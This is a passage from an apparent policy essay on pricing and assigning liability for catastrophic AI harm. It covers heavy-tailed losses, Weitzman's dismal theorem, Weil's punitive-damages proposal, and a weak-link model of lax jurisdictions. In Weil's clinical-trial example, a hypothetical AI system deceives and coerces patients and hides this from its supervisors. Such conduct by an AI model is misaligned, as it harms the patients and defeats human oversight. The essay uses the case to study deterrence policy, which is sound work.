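The first two are at worst uninsurable. More data would solve the first, and more money, for example from a state backstop, would reduce the second. Private insurers can't cover the other two either (Trout considers this obvious for existential risks), but more data or money wouldn't solve them. Extinction, for example, is hard to price. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, but that leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Including them makes the total depend on how many there would have been.

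### When the average does not exist

Statisticians often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars is *x*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more common. When *a* is 1.5, one accident in 1,000 costs more than $100 million, and when *a* is 1, one in 100 does.

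The average loss is 1 plus the area under *x*<sup>−*a*</sup> from 1 upwards. For *a* above 1, that gives

1 + 1/(*a* − 1) = *a*/(*a* − 1)

An exponent of 1.5 gives an average loss of $3 million, and 1.1 gives $11 million. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. If the exponent is 1 and we count every loss above some limit as equal to the limit, raising the limit tenfold adds $2.3 million to the average, however high the limit already is, so the average grows without bound as the limit rises.

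We may not be able to tell from accident records which case we are in. With an exponent of 1.1, one accident in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion, and with 0.9, one in 500 does. In either case, we would probably have seen none that large after 100 accidents, yet the average cost is $11 million with an exponent of 1.1 and infinite with 0.9. Researchers have fitted infinite-mean models to earthquake losses and to the returns on some inventions, as *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) notes. We have no record of AI catastrophes to which we could fit such a model.

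Insurance also stops reducing risk in the usual way. If 100 firms agree to split all their losses equally and the exponent is 1.5, the chance that a firm has to pay some very large amount falls to about a tenth of what it was. With an exponent of 0.5, that chance rises about tenfold, because each firm is now exposed to 99 other firms' disasters and a hundredth of a disaster is still ruinous. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that firms facing such losses would not share them.

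### Comparing two jurisdictions needs a cap

Suppose jurisdiction A has four AI accidents a year with a tail exponent of 1.5, and jurisdiction B has one a year with an exponent of 1. The table shows expected harm if we count any loss above the cap as equal to the cap.

| Cap on each loss | Expected harm in A ($ million a year) | Expected harm in B ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 11.7 | 7.9 |
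| $58 billion | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| $1 trillion | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| None | 12.0 | Infinite |

A looks more dangerous than B if losses are capped at $1 billion, but less dangerous if the cap is $1 trillion. Someone who wanted to show that the two have "similar expected harm" could choose a cap of $58 billion. The world's total wealth is a natural limit on property damage, but it doesn't settle how to count deaths. The earlier example assumed that expected harm is the same in both places, which makes sense for heavy-tailed losses only with a stated cap.

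### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this problem can arise even if nobody assumes a heavy tail at the start. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The argument has four steps:

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. With a standard level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), it is worth 1/*C*², where *C* is future consumption relative to today's. If consumption fell to 1 per cent of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 10,000 times as much as now.
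2. If growth follows a bell curve of known width, disasters become less likely faster than they become worse, and the average value of the extra unit is finite.
3. In reality people have to estimate the width from limited experience. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into one with a heavy tail.
4. Disasters now become worse faster than they become less likely, so the average is infinite. More data doesn't change this, as long as the amount is finite.

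Weitzman then made the value finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If it values survival at 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 per cent. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to the minimum adds 0.01 to the value of the guaranteed unit in the first case and 1 in the second. The unit would be worth 1 if consumption stayed as it is, so the second assumption doubles its value. The "dismal theorem" is that the unit's value grows without limit as the assumed value of survival rises.

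William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the conditions for this were much rarer than Weitzman implied. He made three main objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

The usual formula for valuing consumption treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. But real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive.

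Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history. In a simplified version of the theorem, the average stays finite if risk aversion is less than 1 plus the tail exponent. Declines in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries gave an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for declines of more than 70 per cent. Even with the lower exponent, the average would become infinite only if risk aversion reached about 3.4, well above the 2 that Weitzman used. But this version puts the heavy tail on the level of consumption, while Weitzman's puts it on the logarithm, where disasters get worse much faster. The data also cover only disasters that countries survived, so they are weak evidence about extinction.

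The third objection is that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. If nothing we can do would prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what we choose, however bad they are.

The first objection seems right, but it doesn't fix the comparison between jurisdictions. Treating extinction as finitely bad means choosing a number for how bad it is, and Weitzman argued that the result then depends on that number. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model. Dethier, a philosopher of science, argues that the two economists disagreed less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities policymakers should consider.

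Nordhaus's approach suggests a useful test, which is to raise the cap on losses step by step and see whether the ranking of the two jurisdictions changes. For harm from a chatbot's legal advice, the ranking will soon settle, because each user can lose only a limited amount. Weitzman accepted that the problem disappears where we know in advance that total damage is limited. For a model that could help somebody make a pandemic virus, the ranking may never settle. Nordhaus, who doubted that climate change met the theorem's conditions, listed "robotic enslavement" among the other possibilities that deserve attention.

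### Does only prevention remain?

If nobody can pay for a catastrophe, arguing about who should pay looks pointless. The case for relying on prevention alone has three premises:

1. Some AI disasters would leave nobody able to pay, or nobody to receive the money.
2. Developers won't take more care to avoid a bill that nobody will ever collect.
3. The law can't make developers pay for the disaster at any other time.

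The first premise is fully true only for extinction and for disasters that destroy the legal system. After a smaller catastrophe, even partial compensation would matter to the people who received it. People disagree about how likely the extreme cases are, but the premise requires only that they be possible.

The prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company like Facebook to some extent, as a reader commenting on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* argued, but a company that cannot pay the full damages loses the same amount whether a disaster kills a thousand people or everyone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a developer with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If its owners would lose $1 trillion in the disaster, the risk costs them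 $1 million on average. If the loss to the world is valued at $80 quadrillion, the same risk costs the world $80 billion on average. The gamble is good for the developer but bad for the world as a whole, unless users gain more than $30 billion on average from the product.

The third premise is the weakest. A government could charge developers a fee in advance, as Trout proposes, or courts could make them pay after a smaller accident, as Weil proposes.

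Developers and their customers bear most of the cost of preventing a catastrophe, while people all over the world share the benefit. The law still determines who pays for prevention, even if it can't control who would be harmed.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that suggests things could have gone much worse, its developer should pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe, on top of compensation for the accident.

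Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

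The general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S* is one claimant's punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the expected total of all losses that courts can compensate. In the example, *C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub> is 1/100. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and it equals 1 if halving the injury would halve that risk. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of the same measure over all compensable harms.

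The last ratio matters because a developer could otherwise save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents and leaving the larger danger unaddressed. A patient injured by a deceptive system would receive a large award, and someone who lost money because of a typing error would receive very little.

Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance that increased with the dangerous abilities of their models. A legislature would announce the rules before the first case, since the plan works only if developers expect the damages. Part of the damages could go to an AI safety fund. The boundary between ordinary and punitive damages would start near $10 billion, which Weil takes to be the largest liability policy now available, and would rise if a developer proved that it could insure more. Dedicated AI policies have far lower limits, so the boundary might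 have to start lower.

The developer pays the $2 billion at first, and its customers would eventually cover part of it through higher prices. The injured patients receive far more than they lost. People whom a catastrophe might have killed receive no money, but they face less risk if the developer takes more care. Where the law bars insurers from paying punitive damages, the cautious insurer that Weil wants to involve would have no financial stake in them.

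Weil's main argument for the plan is that a regulator has to know which precautions work, while a court only has to estimate the risk, and does so after a failure has revealed something about the system. Weil was still promoting the framework in early 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026).

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Jurors would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the award falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to disaster, experts would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that, if capable, it would do it. Multiplying the two chances by the harm for each route and adding the results gives a minimum for *N*. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable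 developer would have known at deployment.

Weil replies to sceptics that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that juries needn't be accurate as long as they are right on average. The point about juries holds only if developers can pay the high awards. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $4 billion. A developer with $2 billion in assets then pays only $1 billion on average.

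The heavy tail is a problem here too. The $1 trillion in Weil's example is an assumed average. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, with extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, would raise *N* from $2 billion to $82 billion, so nearly all of the award would come from a remote possibility that experts can hardly estimate.

The plan also depends on warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger. If a system as dangerous as the one in the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of causing such an accident, a $2 billion award costs the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. Courts could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but few developers could pay that. Weil accepts that the plan would work badly if developers expect few warning shots. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises similar doubts about finding suitable accidents and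 adds that developers would get a very noisy signal about what to fix.

### Constitutional limits and foreign courts

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove in these cases. A state legislature could drop that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit the size of the award. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million to a couple whose compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional.

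Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, each patient would receive at most $900,000 in punitive damages, and the developer would pay $90 million, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion. The Court lets judges consider potential harm to the claimant, but even if the catastrophe would have killed every patient, a 0.2 per cent chance of losing a life worth $10 million adds only $20,000 per patient. Nearly all of the $2 billion reflects the risk to other people, and the Court said judges may not use a case to decide other parties' hypothetical claims.

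*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a chapter on the decision, argues that the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages should give way to a state's legitimate reasons for awarding punitive damages. Deterring a catastrophe is presumably such a reason. For now, though, the limit looks like the most serious objection in the United States.

Enforcement abroad is just as doubtful, because the Hague Judgments Convention (HCCH, *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, 2019) lets courts refuse the punitive part of an award. If the clinical trial developer kept its assets in another member country, a court there could enforce the $10 million in compensation and refuse the $2 billion in punitive damages. A developer with assets at home would pay 201 times as much for the same failure, which gives developers a reason to keep their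 money abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

### Licences and limits on activity

Under a licensing system, developers need official approval before releasing a model, so the system works without any payment after a disaster. Weil distrusts letting the government simply approve or reject a model. Officials could instead decide the worst harm the model could do and let the developer release it after buying that much insurance. If the harm had no upper bound, officials would have to choose an arbitrary figure, and a very high one would amount to a ban.

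A tax on large models would be simpler, but Weil thinks it would be poorly targeted. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage.

When nobody agrees on a cap, limits on activity have the advantage that legislators can know they reduce harm without knowing how much harm there is. A rule that halves the number of dangerous deployments and changes nothing else halves expected harm under any cap. Legislators still need a figure to decide whether the reduction justifies developers' lost sales and the products that reach users late or never.

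Weil doubts that any rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability could guarantee safety, and such a ban would be extremely hard to enforce. Weil also rejects the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act as a template, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody yet knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI.

### One lax jurisdiction

Suppose ten countries have frontier developers, and a catastrophe that starts in any of them would harm people everywhere. Each country's chance of causing one in a given year is one in 10,000 under strict rules and one in 100 under lax rules.

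| Rules | Chance of a catastrophe each year |
|---|---|
| All ten countries strict | 0.10% |
| Nine strict, one lax | 1.09% |
| Nine twice as safe as strict, one lax | 1.04% |

Among ten countries, a single lax one makes the world about eleven times as dangerous, and the other nine can barely reduce that danger by tightening their own rules. Under this weak-link problem, people in the strict countries pay for precautions and still bear most of the risk the lax country creates.

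As in the earlier race to the bottom, the lax country has little reason to change if most of the harm would fall elsewhere, but the other countries could pay it to adopt strict rules. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, 95 per cent of it in the other nine countries, and strict rules would cost the lax country $2 billion a year. The rules would save the other nine about $9.4 billion a year on average, so they could pay the $2 billion and still gain about $7.4 billion. Their taxpayers would then be funding precautions in another country, and other governments might threaten to weaken their own rules to get similar payments.

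Liability can't easily fix this across borders, because foreign judgments are hard to enforce. It would also be of little use if the lax country's government took over AI development, since private lawsuits start to fail in that case, as Weil points out. He adds that companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for foreign governments. A model built under strict rules could therefore end up in a lax country without its developer moving there.

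The example overstates how many countries matter. Lax rules in a country with no frontier developer add little to the danger unless a developer moves there or somebody there modifies a powerful model that anyone can download. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the risk, and an agreement without either of them would leave much of it in place.
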